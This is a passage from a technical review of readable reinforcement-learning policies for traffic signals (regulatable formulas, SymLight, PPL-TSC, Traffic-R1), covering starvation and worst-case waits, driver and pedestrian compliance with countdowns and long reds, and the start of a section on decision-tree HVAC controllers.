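The conflict monitor is a piece of hardware separate from the control software. According to the patent *Methods and apparatus for an improved signal monitor*, it detects and responds to conflicting or otherwise improper signals, including those caused by a malfunctioning controller. In Texas, under TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual*, the junction then flashes red in every direction. Washington State's transport department (WSDOT) has a test procedure for the monitor in each controller cabinet. The monitor checks the signals at run time and works the same way whether a person,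 a decision tree or a neural network chose the phase.

With these layers in place, engineers still have to test the software and the monitor, but they don't have to verify the learned policy against the five rules. None of those rules limits how long a driver can wait at a red light, though. That depends on how the policy chooses among permitted phases, and a readable formula could help here.

### A score that moves in one direction

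Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2020), in *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*, propose a policy that calculates a score *g*(*s*, Φ) for each phase Φ in state *s* and picks the phase with the highest score. They call the score "regulatable" if, for every measured quantity *s*ᵢ, the derivative ∂*g*/∂*s*ᵢ exists and never changes sign between states, which makes the score monotonic in each input. For example, if a longer southbound queue raises a phase's score in one state, it cannot lower that score in another.

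At one junction, a simple formula that adds up four weighted measurements per movement gave westbound traffic 22.53 points and eastbound traffic 19.31, so the westbound green stayed on although eastbound cars were waiting to turn left. Ault and colleagues identify the main reason as the formula's largest weight, 11.04, which applies to the speed of vehicles approaching in the westbound left-turn lane. If the eastbound turning lane is too short for its queue, an engineer can raise the weight on that queue from 5.32 so that the lane gets its green sooner. A neural network has no single number that an engineer could adjust to do this.

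The full formula multiplies a traffic factor by a clearance factor:

*g*(*s*, Φ) = [Σ (*w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)^*p*ᵢ] × [Σ (*v*ⱼ*f*ⱼ)^*q*ⱼ].

The first sum covers the phase's two movements and six measurements for each: the number of stopped vehicles, the number approaching, total stopped time, average stopped time, the average queue per lane and the average speed of approaching vehicles. The second sum covers four flags *f*ⱼ, which show whether switching from the current phase to Φ needs a full all-red, a partial clearance, a shorter clearance or none. The flag that applies is 1 and the others are 0, so the formula can penalise switches that waste time.

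Training sets the weights *w* and *v* and the exponents *p* and *q*. Each phase has 2 × 6 measurements, each with a weight and an exponent, which makes 24 parameters. Four flags add another 8, for a total of 32 per phase. A standard junction with eight phases therefore has 256 parameters, and the 11-phase junction that Ault and colleagues simulated has 352.

### Training the formula

Ordinary Q-learning failed when Ault and colleagues applied it directly to the formula, which is too simple to represent expected total rewards (Q-values). They therefore trained a neural network alongside it. The formula controls the simulated signals from the start of training, the network learns Q-values from the results, and the formula learns to make the choices that the network would make. VIPER needs a finished network before it can start copying.

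The three training variants differ in how closely the formula has to match the network. Suppose the network gives three phases values of 10, 9 and 2. Deep Regulatable Q-learning (DRQ) trains the formula to produce those same numbers. The softmax variant (DRSQ) requires only the same gaps between them, so 1, 0 and −7 would also work. The hardmax variant (DRHQ) requires only that the same phase get the highest value, which is enough for control because the controller always picks that phase.

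Ault and colleagues tested the variants on a simulation of a busy junction in Murray, Utah, using traffic counts from three days in 2019. Between 45,000 and 61,000 vehicles passed through the junction in 14 hours. They compared the variants with an actuated signal, a common type that serves movements in a fixed order and uses vehicle detectors to decide when to end each green. DRQ did badly, but DRHQ reduced average delay by up to 19.4%. DRHQ outperformed the actuated signal after one simulated day on the two quieter days' traffic, and after 20 on the busiest day's.

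The unrestricted network did better still, so restricting the policy to a readable formula worsened performance, but part of the gap came from the training method. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that tries many sets of parameters and concentrates on the best, found settings for the same formula that came close to the network, with up to 30% less delay than the actuated signal. However, it needed more than 4,000 simulated days to settle, and some of the settings it tried failed to clear the traffic at all.

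These results may not carry over to a real street. The actuated signal could hold a green for up to 300 seconds, and a better-tuned one might have narrowed the gap. The learned policies could set greens as short as 3 seconds, too short for anyone to cross a main road on foot, and all their inputs concern vehicles. With a realistic minimum green for pedestrians, the policies would have fewer chances to react to traffic.

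### Checking the proof

Ault and colleagues prove in a lemma that their formula is regulatable. They differentiate the score with respect to one measurement and get a power of that measurement, which is never negative, multiplied by terms that they treat as constant. One of these terms, the clearance factor, doesn't contain any of the six measurements, but it depends on which phase is currently green, which is part of the state. For each phase, the clearance factor can therefore take four values, one for each flag. If some are positive and others negative, the effect of a longer queue changes direction with the current phase.

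For example, suppose a phase scores 2 × queue × C, where the clearance factor C is 1 if the switch needs no clearance and −0.5 if it needs a full all-red. Ten more cars add 20 points to the phase's score while it is green, but subtract 10 while a conflicting phase is green. Drivers at the red light would be less likely to get a green as their queue grew. The proof establishes only that a longer queue always moves the score in the same direction as long as the current phase doesn't change.

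The lemma holds if, for each phase, the four clearance factors are all at least zero or all at most zero. Training starts with every parameter at 1, but Ault and colleagues give no rule to keep the weights positive afterwards. A negative weight with a fractional exponent can also leave the formula without a real value, and an exponent between 0 and 1 gives an infinite slope at zero. Positive weights and exponents of at least 1 avoid these problems. An engineer could require both during training, or check the finished formula, which has 32 clearance factors for a standard junction.

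Another difficulty is that the definition considers a change in one measurement while the others stay the same, but on a street they change together. For example, a score that adds the number of stopped cars to their average stopped time in seconds is regulatable, because both have a positive weight. One car that has waited 30 seconds scores 1 + 30 = 31. When a second car pulls up behind it, the average falls to 15 seconds and the score drops to 2 + 15 = 17, so the car's arrival makes a green less likely. Using total stopped time instead of the average would fix this, because a newly stopped car doesn't change the total.

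Even with a correct proof of monotonicity, an engineer would still have to check whether a longer queue raises or lowers the score, because the definition requires only a consistent direction. A formula in which a longer queue always lowers the score is monotonic but would be disastrous at a junction. In the standard layout, checking the direction means reading 96 traffic weights with their exponents, and the clearance factors that multiply them.

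### A side road that never gets a green

A formula can have sensible signs throughout and still leave someone waiting forever, a problem computer scientists call starvation. Suppose a main road scores a constant 20 because traffic on it never stops, and a side road scores 2 points per waiting car. Two cars on the side road score only 4, so they never get a green light unless others join them. The signal obeys all five rules, and its average delay looks excellent because nearly all the vehicles are on the main road.

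The remedy is to make waiting count. If the side road also gains 0.1 points for every second that each car has waited, its score after *t* seconds is

2 × 2 + 0.1 × 2*t* = 4 + 0.2*t*.

This reaches 20 after 80 seconds, and the cars get a green light at the next decision. A single car scores 2 + 0.1*t* and waits 180 seconds.

To guarantee a maximum wait, an engineer needs to know more than the side road's formula. If the main road's score rises to 30 in the rush hour, the two cars wait 130 seconds. Without a cap on the main road's score, the wait has no upper limit. It then depends on how much traffic arrives, which an engineer can't determine by reading the policy. It is usually easier to add a separate rule to the controller software, such as serving any phase with a waiting vehicle once a set time has passed since its last green. With a timer and a working detector, this rule becomes an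 action constraint. Chen and colleagues mention a design that penalises long reds during training, which would make long waits rarer but wouldn't rule them out.

Ault and colleagues' formula includes total stopped time, so it can prevent starvation if training gives that input enough weight. Some of its successors lack that input.

### Searching for shorter formulas

Ault and colleagues fixed the shape of the formula in advance and used training to set its numbers. In *π-Light* (2024), Gu, Zhang and colleagues automated the choice of shape as well. Their policy is a short program in a small language they designed for traffic signals. Monte Carlo tree search builds the program piece by piece, spending more time on partial programs that have led to good results. The programs worked better than neural networks in cities other than the one they were trained for, and they can run on very cheap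 hardware.

*SymLight* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025) uses the same kind of search to build a formula from eight measurements and at most six basic arithmetic operators. The search adds one symbol at a time, then runs the complete formula in a traffic simulator and evaluates it by average travel time. The formula gives each movement a score, and a phase's score is the sum of its movements' scores. The minimum of 20 seconds per action and the 3-second all-red period are set outside the formula, so no formula the search finds can violate them.

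On a simulated junction in Hangzhou, vehicles took 90.1 seconds on average under SymLight and 92.3 under π-Light. On a row of four junctions in Los Angeles, the times were 410 and 446 seconds. Under MaxPressure, a well-known handwritten rule that favours movements with long queues and free road ahead, vehicles took 121 seconds in Hangzhou and 588 in Los Angeles.

One of the Hangzhou formulas is

priority = LI × DI².

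LI is the number of vehicles in the incoming lane divided by the combined capacity of the incoming and outgoing lanes. DI is the number of vehicles close enough to get through in one green light, divided by the number at the whole junction. Liao and colleagues also show a second formula, LI × min(DI, DI²). Since DI lies between 0 and 1, DI² is never larger than DI, so the second formula reduces to LI × DI² and is the same policy as the first. Nobody could establish that two neural networks were the same policy by reading them.

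Reading the formula also reveals a weakness. If two lanes have the same capacity and all their vehicles are close to the junction, each lane's priority is proportional to the cube of its number of vehicles, so three cars count for 27 and two cars for 8. A steady flow of 600 cars an hour, or one every six seconds, always puts at least three cars within 20 seconds of the junction. Two cars in a competing side lane would therefore keep waiting for as long as the flow lasted. None of SymLight's eight inputs measures how long a vehicle has waited, so even a longer search cannot find a formula that accounts for waiting time.

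### PPL-TSC: a language model writes the formula

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, combine this kind of search with distillation. In their method, PPL-TSC, a large language model writes formulas to imitate the recorded decisions of a teacher network. The score of phase *p* is

U(*p*) = *f*(*x*ₚ) + βₚ,

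where *f* is a formula that all junctions share, *x*ₚ stands for the phase's traffic measurements, and βₚ is a constant for that phase at that junction.

The search repeats four steps: generation, review, calibration and evaluation. In generation, the language model receives a list of the available measurements and writes *f* as a short piece of code, with a few sentences of justification. In later rounds it also receives an earlier formula with its results and writes a variation. In review, a program tests the code and returns any failures to the language model for repair. Calibration keeps *f* fixed and adjusts the constants β so that the policy agrees with the teacher as often as possible. Evaluation adds two grades. The first is the share of recorded situations in which the formula and the teacher choose the same phase. The second is 1 if the average travel time is no longer than the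 teacher's, and falls towards 0 as the travel time increases beyond that. A new formula replaces the one it was based on only if its total is higher. By default, the search works with five formulas for up to five rounds, and the language model costs about 4 US cents per search.

Xie and colleagues needed to grade formulas on both agreement and travel time because selecting for only one worsened the other. With both grades, agreement was 64% and travel times were 8% shorter than the teacher's. Selecting by agreement alone raised agreement to 68% but made travel times 14% longer than the teacher's. Selecting by travel time alone made them 13% shorter than the teacher's but cut agreement to 55%.

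### What the review catches

The review first checks that the code runs, uses only permitted measurements and returns a finite number, even if every traffic measurement is zero or at its maximum. It then applies three tests based on traffic engineering. More demand for a phase must not lower its score, and setting demand to zero must not raise it. A phase also must not score lower just because it is already green, a rule that discourages needless switching.

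The demand test covers only selected points. The program takes recorded situations, multiplies one measurement by 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5, and checks that the score never falls along the way. If the longest recorded queue were 20 cars, the test would stop at 30, and a formula whose score collapsed at 35 could pass. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a formula may pass and still misbehave in situations outside the tests. For a short formula, an engineer can do better by hand. The one that PPL-TSC found for a junction in Hangzhou, with a network called MPLight as teacher, is

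*f* = P_sum + P_max + 0.15 × I.

Pressure is the number of vehicles upstream minus the number downstream, scaled to a standard range. P_sum is the sum of the pressures for the directions the phase serves, P_max is the largest of them, and I is 1 if the phase is already green and 0 otherwise. Every coefficient is positive, so more pressure raises the score at every possible input. The formula matched its teacher in 93% of situations and gave an average travel time of 84.0 seconds, compared with 86.0 for the teacher and 104.0 for MaxPressure.

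Engineers also need to check the constants, because the review takes place before calibration. For the four phases at this junction, the constants are 0.42, 0.42, 0.24 and −0.34. If a phase with the constant 0.42 is green and its road is empty, it scores 0.15 + 0.42 = 0.57. The last phase can then turn green only if its P_sum + P_max exceeds 0.57 + 0.34 = 0.91. A lone car contributes to both terms, so its scaled pressure has to be above 0.455. If the scaling gives one car less than that, the car will wait at a red light at an empty junction until more cars join it.

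The review also has no test for the longest wait. A formula that imitates another network, CoLight, on a row of five junctions in Atlanta passed all the checks:

*f* = V + 0.2 × I × V²,

where V is the phase's vehicle demand. Taking V as a plain count and ignoring the constants, a green phase with ten vehicles scores 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30. A phase at red gets no bonus, so it needs more than 30 vehicles to win. As long as the busy road keeps ten vehicles on its approach, a queue of 25 on the other road stays where it is. This formula nevertheless reduced the average travel time from 339 to 318 seconds. An engineer can spot the problem in a minute by putting numbers into the formula, which is a good argument for having a formula. But someone has to think of doing it.

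### Agreement and travel time

Xie and colleagues tested PPL-TSC with five teacher networks on seven simulated road layouts, each with five versions of the traffic. EcoLight normally decides only whether to keep the current phase or move to the next. It appears twice because they also tested formulas that could choose any phase.

| Teacher | Agreement with teacher | Mean change in travel time | No slower than teacher |
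|---|---|---|---|
| CoLight | 71% | 11.5% shorter | 17 of 35 |
| FRAP | 63% | 11.8% shorter | 24 of 35 |
| MPLight | 73% | 0.5% shorter | 21 of 35 |
| EcoLight, keep or switch | 84% | 18.1% longer | 15 of 35 |
| EcoLight, any phase | 48% | 22.7% shorter | 30 of 35 |
| TinyLight | 64% | 8.4% longer | 21 of 35 |

A few extreme cases dominate some of these averages. The formulas copied from CoLight were slower than CoLight itself in 18 of the 35 cases, but on the Manhattan layout they cut the average travel time from 1,669 to 608 seconds, because CoLight had failed badly there. That is still poor compared with MPLight's 195 seconds on the same streets.

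The formulas that copied EcoLight's keep-or-switch decisions had the highest agreement but also the worst average change in travel time. On the Jinan layout, travel times rose from 379 to 765 seconds. One wrong switch changes the current phase, which changes the choices at the next decision, so errors build up, as they do when a copied tree drifts away from the states its teacher visits. The cause was a missing input. EcoLight compares demand on the green side with demand on the red side, but the formula scored each phase using only that phase's demand. When Xie and colleagues gave the formula both demands, agreement rose to 94% and travel times became 2.7% shorter than EcoLight's.

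Xie and colleagues also adapted π-Light and SymLight to learn from the same recorded MPLight decisions, then tested all the resulting policies on road layouts that weren't used in training. PPL-TSC's formulas averaged 233 seconds, SymLight's 275 and π-Light's 306. This comparison doesn't settle which of the original methods is best, because π-Light and SymLight originally learn without a teacher and Xie and colleagues had to rebuild SymLight from its description.

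### Traffic unlike the training data

An engineer who approves a signal policy has to consider days with unusual traffic. Xie and colleagues simulated a 50% surge in demand and an accident that closed the busiest approach, each lasting a fifth of the run. The formulas were no slower than the networks they imitate in 223 of 420 cases, and 1.1% faster on average. A formula is therefore about as robust as its network, but the comparison doesn't show whether either kept traffic moving acceptably.

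Kwesiga and colleagues tested a neural network instead of a formula, and made the comparison more demanding by optimising the actuated signal separately for each traffic pattern. On the pattern used in training, the learned policy reduced delay by 11 to 32%, depending on the movement. On a very different pattern, a policy trained on a single pattern caused longer delays than the actuated signal for eastbound traffic going straight or turning left. A policy trained on three patterns still did better for most movements.

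Even the better policy slightly increased the delay for two left turns that carried only 60 vehicles an hour. Kwesiga and colleagues explain that training minimises the total delay at the junction, so movements with very little traffic may get less priority. This is a mild form of the side road's problem. The masking guaranteed every minimum green and clearance time, but it did not protect low-traffic movements from longer delays.

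Another simulation study, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), found that a learned policy for one junction handled traffic on days not in its training data while keeping to realistic timing limits. The study left out the effects of neighbouring junctions, where a green light at one sends a queue to the next.

### Use on real streets

Almost all the evidence so far comes from simulators. In 2022, Chen and colleagues knew of no deployed signal controller based on reinforcement learning. Adaptive signals of any kind are uncommon. Liao and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that fewer than 5% of signalised junctions in North America have them. Some researchers have tried to make their simulations more realistic. For *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), a German team counted vehicles, cyclists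 and pedestrians at a real junction for 70 minutes of the afternoon rush hour and trained a policy on simulated traffic with the same mix.

A learned policy that is not a formula has since gone into service. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with three billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic with expert guidance. The paper reports that the model now manages signals that affect more than 55,000 drivers a day, and that it has shortened average queues by more than 5% and halved the operators' workload.

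Traffic-R1 produces written reasoning along with its decisions, which may help an operator follow what it is doing. An engineer cannot use that reasoning to check a constraint, because each explanation covers one decision and the model may produce a different decision in a similar situation. With LI × DI², an engineer can work out in two minutes what the policy will do for every possible combination of queues. For a policy like Traffic-R1, the engineer has to rely on the permitted actions, the controller software and the conflict monitor to enforce the signal rules, and on a separate limit to prevent endless waits.

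Choosing phases freely also makes signals harder for road users to predict, a problem that engineers would not find by inspecting the formula. Conventional signals follow a fixed sequence, and *LLMLight* (2023), an earlier project that used language models to control signals, lists the loss of that predictability among the obstacles to real use.

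## Traffic signals: what drivers and pedestrians expect

People who know a junction know which green follows which and roughly how long the red lasts, and drivers facing a green guess whether it will hold until they arrive. A learned controller that can choose any phase at every decision is harder to predict. It may skip a phase or serve it out of turn, end a green after 20 seconds on one occasion and 60 on the next, and leave a minor road at red for as long as the main road is busy.

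### The order of greens

Under cyclic control, the phases follow a fixed order and the controller decides only how long each lasts. *GuideLight* (2024), a project to make learned controllers meet industry requirements, calls this intuitive for drivers and warns that unstable cycle times disrupt them. *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) also justifies a fixed order by drivers' expectations and safety. Both papers present these claims as common knowledge and give no measurements.

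A driver who has learnt that their green always follows the cross street's may start rolling when the cross traffic stops, even if the controller is giving the next green to someone else. Some cities already accept this risk. *HumanLight* (2023) reports that signals in Amsterdam skip and shorten phases, so researchers could count early starts there and compare them with those at fixed-order junctions.

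### How long people wait at a red light

The effect of long reds is better documented, especially for pedestrians. Researchers in Miami-Dade County, Florida, experimented with two push-button crossings located between junctions. After a pedestrian pressed the button, the lights could respond only once the traffic had had its minimum green. The researchers set this minimum to 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, and watched whether people who had pressed the button waited for the WALK signal. FDOT's *Miami-Dade Pedestrian Safety Project* gives the results:

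| Minimum green for traffic | Waited for WALK, SW 18th Street | Waited for WALK, Alton Road | Cycles with a pedestrian trapped mid-road, Alton Road | Mean pedestrian delay, Alton Road | Mean vehicle delay, Alton Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 82% | 98% | 0% | 15 s | 15.0 s |
| 1 minute | 65% | 85% | 19% | 37 s | 7.5 s |
| 2 minutes | 61% | 64% | 23% | 47 s | 5.1 s |

This is strong evidence because each crossing's width and traffic stayed the same while the timing changed. A Portland report, *Reducing Pedestrian Delay at Half Signals*, puts the threshold for good compliance at 30 seconds, but it relies partly on the same experiment.

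Comparisons between junctions give less clear results. Pellecuer and Chusseau, in *Understanding pedestrian red light violation*, observed 6,623 pedestrians at ten junctions in Montreal and found no clear effect of the maximum waiting time. *A Geographical and Temporal Risk Evaluation Method for Red-Light Violations by Pedestrians*, which covers 4,586 pedestrians in Suzhou, found that longer reds reduced the risk of a violation as the wait went on. Long reds tend to occur on wide, busy roads, where fewer people dare to cross against the light, and this can hide the effect of impatience. In Montreal, fewer people crossed on red at busier roads. The FHWA concludes from the Miami experiments that violations depend on both waiting time and perceived risk.

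People on electric bikes and scooters also lose patience at red lights. Huan and Yang (2014) filmed them for *Waiting Endurance Time Estimation of Electric Two-Wheelers at Signalized Intersections*. When the light turned green before a rider lost patience, the footage showed only the minimum time that rider would have waited. They therefore used survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for patients still alive when a trial ends. They estimated that half of the riders would not wait through a red light of 49 seconds or more, while a quarter would still obey it after 100 seconds. About 13% hardly waited at all.

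A controller trained in a simulator may never encounter people who cross against the signal. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of 160 papers on learned signals, only one of which took account of pedestrians. If simulated road users always obey, the reward penalises a two-minute red on a side road only slightly. On a real street, some of the people waiting there will cross before the light changes.

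### Countdown displays

A countdown display shows the seconds left until the light changes, so studies of these displays show how people behave when they can predict a signal exactly.

The results for drivers conflict. *A before-and-after study on green signal countdown device installation* (Lum and Halim, 2006) reports that red-light running at a Singapore junction fell by about 65% in the first six weeks after the junction got a green countdown, but later rose almost to its old level. The number of drivers who stopped at amber increased about sixfold, and most of that increase lasted.

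*Driver responses to green and red vehicular signal countdown displays* (Chiou and Chang, 2010) compares two neighbouring junctions in Taiwan, one with a green countdown and one without. Among vehicles within 20 metres of the stop line when the light turned red, 17 of 59 ran the light with the countdown and 9 of 16 without it. However, drivers at the countdown junction disagreed more about when to stop. The dilemma zone, the stretch of road where between 10% and 90% of drivers decide to stop, was 58 metres long with the countdown and 30 metres without it. A longer zone makes it more likely that one driver brakes while the driver behind expects both to get through.

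Chiou and Chang also cite a government study of 187 Taiwanese junctions that compared crashes in the year before and the year after installation. Crashes with injuries or deaths doubled at junctions with green countdowns, halved at those with red countdowns and rose by 19% at those with both. Authorities often install new equipment where crashes have recently peaked, and crashes there tend to fall anyway. This could explain some of the halving but not the doubling. At a Taipei junction that Chiou and Chang filmed themselves, a red countdown at first reduced the number of drivers who set off early, but the effect had disappeared after four and a half months.

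Singapore has since decided against the displays. The Singapore Police Force's *LTA and Traffic Police to Continue to Study Ways to Improve Road Safety* (2024) reports that a six-month trial at one junction did not improve safety, because some motorists sped up to beat the timer. Researchers at Oregon State University did not see this when 55 people drove through simulated junctions. With a green countdown, drivers in the dilemma zone were about 13% more likely to stop, and they braked more gently. But people in a simulator gain nothing by arriving earlier, so the Singapore trial is better evidence of whether drivers speed up to beat the timer.

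Pan, Yang and colleagues reviewed 46 papers in *Impact of countdown signals on traffic safety and efficiency* (2023) and found the same disagreement. The studies disagree partly because they measured different things at different times. In one of the New Delhi studies they summarise, a green countdown came with fewer red-light violations but higher speeds, so it would have looked like a success if only violations had been counted. A countdown helps cautious drivers stop in time, but it also lets aggressive drivers judge how fast they need to go to get through.

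Pedestrian countdowns have a better record. In Montreal, 11% of pedestrians crossed on red at junctions with a countdown and 24% at those without, although the junctions also differed in other ways. At one Miami Beach junction, violations fell from 48% to 6% after countdown displays were installed, but a long time passed between the two measurements. At a second junction, they fell from 38% to 29%. The Miami Beach displays show how long pedestrians have left to finish crossing, not how long until the next WALK, so they can't have worked by making the wait more predictable.

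### Forecasts sent to vehicles

A countdown works only if the time of the next change is known in advance, as it is with a fixed-time signal. According to the Oregon State University researchers, an actuated signal typically changes one to four seconds after the decision to change, which leaves too little time for a useful countdown. A controller that chooses freely every few seconds has the same problem.

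Some cars now receive forecasts of when a traffic light will change, and speed-advice systems use these to help drivers avoid stopping. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 300 metres from a red light, which it would reach in about 22 seconds. If the light is forecast to turn green in 25 seconds, the system advises 43 km/h so that the car arrives just as the light changes. If the light changes five seconds late, the driver has to brake anyway, and if it changes five seconds early, the driver slowed down unnecessarily. *Optimization of Vehicle Trajectories Considering Uncertainty in Actuated Traffic Signal Timings* (2022) found that forecast errors matter more when the time to green is close to the car's arrival time, as in this example.

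*Predicting Coordinated Actuated Traffic Signal Change Times using LSTM Neural Networks* (2020) describes optimising the signal and giving drivers good speed advice as conflicting objectives. An actuated green lasts longer if more vehicles pass over the detectors, so predicting when it will end requires predicting which vehicles will arrive. Even so, in the simulations of *Speed Advisory System Using Real-Time Actuated Traffic Light Phase Length Prediction* (2021), an algorithm that predicted whether a vehicle would get through an actuated signal was over 95% accurate on average and at least 89% accurate in the worst case. Those simulations left out queues, which are common at real junctions.

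The largest measurement comes from Hamburg, where about 91% of signalised junctions can adapt to traffic. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Green*, Jeschor, Matthes and colleagues (2024) recorded 18,009 individual lights for four weeks and reconstructed 424 million cycles. They used two measures of instability. *Cycle discrepancy* is the number of seconds in which two cycles of the same light show different colours. If the green runs from second 10 to second 30 in one cycle and from 13 to 33 in another, the discrepancy is 6 seconds. *Wait time diversity* is the number of different waits between greens divided by the total number of waits. An hour with 40 waits of only four different lengths scores 10%.

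Forecasting methods can cope with one kind of instability, so a light is hard to predict only if both measures are high. Jeschor and colleagues set the limits at 5 seconds and 20%. They grouped the data by light and by hour of the week, and both measures exceeded the limits in only 12% of the groups. Most lights kept a constant cycle length and moved their green phases by a few seconds at most. The researchers used medians, which hide occasional erratic cycles, and they measured how regular the lights were but did not test forecasts. Still, the result shows that a signal can respond to traffic and remain fairly predictable if it adapts within a stable cycle. It does not show that learned policies without a cycle are predictable.

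### Does an opaque policy lower compliance?

Several papers on readable policies claim that road users benefit from them too. Liao and colleagues, who built SymLight, write that drivers do not understand how an opaque controller decides, which reduces compliance and may lead to frustration and unsafe driving, but they give no evidence for this. Direct evidence would have to come from a street with a learned controller. Traffic-R1, a language model, is now in service, but its reported results do not cover road users' compliance, so the claim is still a conjecture.

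The experiments with conventional signals suggest other causes. At Alton Road, the share of pedestrians who waited ranged from 64% to 98%, although they knew no more about the control logic on one day than on another. At two Miami Beach junctions, FDOT tested a call button that confirmed each request with a visible and audible response but did not explain how the controller worked. The share of button-pressers who waited for WALK rose from 51% to 73% at one junction and from 82% to 86% at the other.

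Opacity could still have some effect of its own, but publishing the formula would hardly help a driver predict the light. Under SymLight's formula, LI × DI², a lane's priority can grow with the cube of its number of cars. A driver in a lane of five cars, competing with a lane of four, could work out that their lane leads by 125 to 64. If two more cars join the other lane, it leads by 216 to 125. The driver can't see those cars coming, and the formula doesn't predict them. Even a neural network that nobody can read may control only the length of each green in a fixed cycle, so every regular user of the junction will know which green comes next.

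### Expectations that engineers can check

Engineers can turn some of these expectations into action constraints, the simplest of which is a fixed phase order. If the policy can only keep the current phase or move to the next, training cannot change the order, and an engineer can confirm this from the list of permitted actions.

A fixed cycle causes longer delays than letting the controller choose phases freely. *Back to Basics* (2021) compared the two designs for a learned controller, and free choice performed better at every junction tested. One reason is that a mistake lasts longer in a fixed cycle, because each action determines which ones are available next. A fixed cycle also makes training harder. *DynLight* (2022), which notes that real deployments usually require a fixed order, trains its policy with free choice and then replaces the part that selects phases with a fixed cycle. The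 part that sets the green times then runs under an order it wasn't trained on, so an engineer should test the combination as a new policy.

A fixed order also makes it easy to guarantee a maximum wait. Suppose a signal has four phases, no green may exceed 40 seconds, and each change takes 5 seconds of yellow and all-red. A driver who just misses a green waits for one change and then for three other greens with their changes, or 5 + 3 × 45 = 140 seconds. The engineer can calculate this without a traffic model. With greens of up to 300 seconds, which the actuated signal in Ault and colleagues' simulation allowed, the maximum wait is 920 seconds, or more than 15 minutes. Skipping phases with nobody waiting shortens the wait for everyone else, but the guarantee then depends on the detectors, and a cyclist they miss could wait indefinitely.

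If the policy chooses phases freely, a timer can limit the wait, but the longest wait will exceed the timer's setting. Suppose the timer calls any phase that has been waiting for 120 seconds, serves the longest wait first and gives each phase only a minimum green of 10 seconds. When a driver's 120 seconds are up, another phase may have just turned green and two more may be ahead in the queue. The driver then waits another 3 × 15 = 45 seconds. To guarantee a maximum wait of 120 seconds, the engineer has to set the timer to 75 seconds.

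People may not wait for a green light even when the signal guarantees a maximum wait. Many of the riders in Huan and Yang's study would have run the light long before 140 seconds. Lowering the four-phase signal's limit to 60 seconds would require capping every green at about 13 seconds, and the junction would then spend more than a quarter of its time changing between phases. The same conflict between short waits and traffic flow arose on a real street, at the Alton Road crossing, where cutting the minimum green from two minutes to 30 seconds tripled the mean vehicle delay, from 5 to 15 seconds.

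A controller can also commit in advance to when a green will end. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) trains agents to plan a predictable cycle. If the controller software blocks any change to the plan once the cycle has begun, it can send vehicles exact switching times for the rest of that cycle. Engineers can check that it blocks changes without examining the learned policy. However, the signal can't respond to anyone who arrives after the plan is fixed until the next cycle. Showing drivers a countdown on the street is a separate decision, and the results from Taiwan and Singapore are a reason for caution.

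## Building heating and cooling: checking every branch of a decision tree

Most legal limits at a junction apply to the signal's commands, but the most important limit in an office is on the room's temperature, which no policy commands directly. The policy issues a setpoint, a target temperature for the heating and cooling equipment. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) defines limits on the setpoint that a program can check on every branch of a decision tree, but it relies on an estimate of the room's future temperature.

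### Different setpoints in identical conditions

The controller that the decision tree is meant to replace learns a model of the building from past records. Given a zone's temperature, the weather, the number of people present and the setpoint, the model predicts the zone's temperature 15 minutes later. To choose a setpoint, the controller generates 1,000 random sequences of 20 setpoints, predicts the effect of each over the next five hours and applies the first setpoint of the best sequence. It repeats this process every 15 minutes.

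An and colleagues ran this controller ten times through the same simulated day, with identical weather and occupancy. At one point in the day, it chose a heating setpoint of 15 degrees in more than 10% of cases and 22 degrees in more than 10%, and no value in between was clearly the most common. The choices vary because the controller searches at random. With nine possible heating setpoints, there are about 10¹⁹ sequences of 20, so a sample of 1,000 almost never contains the best one, and each run ends up with a different sequence instead.

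They conclude that the controller must be suboptimal, since settings that use such different amounts of energy can't all be the best. The more basic problem for an engineer is that nobody can check what the policy does in a given situation if its output changes from run to run.

### One setpoint per situation

To get a single answer, An and colleagues run the random search many times for the same situation and keep the most frequent setpoint. If 20 degrees came up in 12 of 30 runs, 21 degrees in 10 and 15 degrees in 8, they would record 20 degrees but not how close the counts were.

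Each recorded situation took 16.8 seconds to compute on a powerful desktop computer. The model has five continuous inputs: the zone's temperature and the outdoor temperature, humidity, wind and sunshine. Dividing each into 20 steps gives 3.2 million combinations, which would take about 20 months to compute at that rate. An and colleagues therefore took their situations from the building's own records and added a little random noise to every number, so that the tree's training data would also cover conditions close to the recorded ones.

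The noise has to be small enough for the data to remain typical of the place. A test compared noisy data for Pittsburgh with data for New York, which has the same climate classification. The noise was small enough if the noisy data resembled the original Pittsburgh data more closely than the New York data did. In the main experiments, the noise was 1% of each variable's standard deviation. If the outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 6 degrees, that is 0.06 degrees, so the tree learns very little about weather that isn't in the building's records.

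CART, the tree-fitting algorithm that VIPER also uses, then builds a tree from these records. The method omits VIPER's step of putting the tree in control to collect the situations that the tree's mistakes lead to.

### Two rules and an estimate

The comfort range is 20 to 23.5 degrees in winter and 23 to 26 in summer. If *s* is the zone's temperature, *d* the weather and occupancy, and π(*s*, *d*) the setpoint, the winter criteria for occupied hours are:

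- **Too warm:** if *s* > 23.5, then π(*s*, *d*) < *s*.
- **Too cold:** if *s* < 20, then π(*s*, *d*) > *s*.
- **Comfortable:** if *s* is between 20 and 23.5, the estimated probability of staying in that range must exceed a threshold chosen by the building manager.

The too-warm and too-cold rules specify only the direction of the response, because the right size depends on how fast the zone's temperature is changing. A zone half a degree too warm may already be cooling quickly, and the lowest possible setpoint could take it below the comfort range before the next decision.

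Both rules compare one of the tree's inputs with its output, so they are action constraints. The comfort criterion is an outcome constraint, and checking it requires the learned building model.

### Checking the branches

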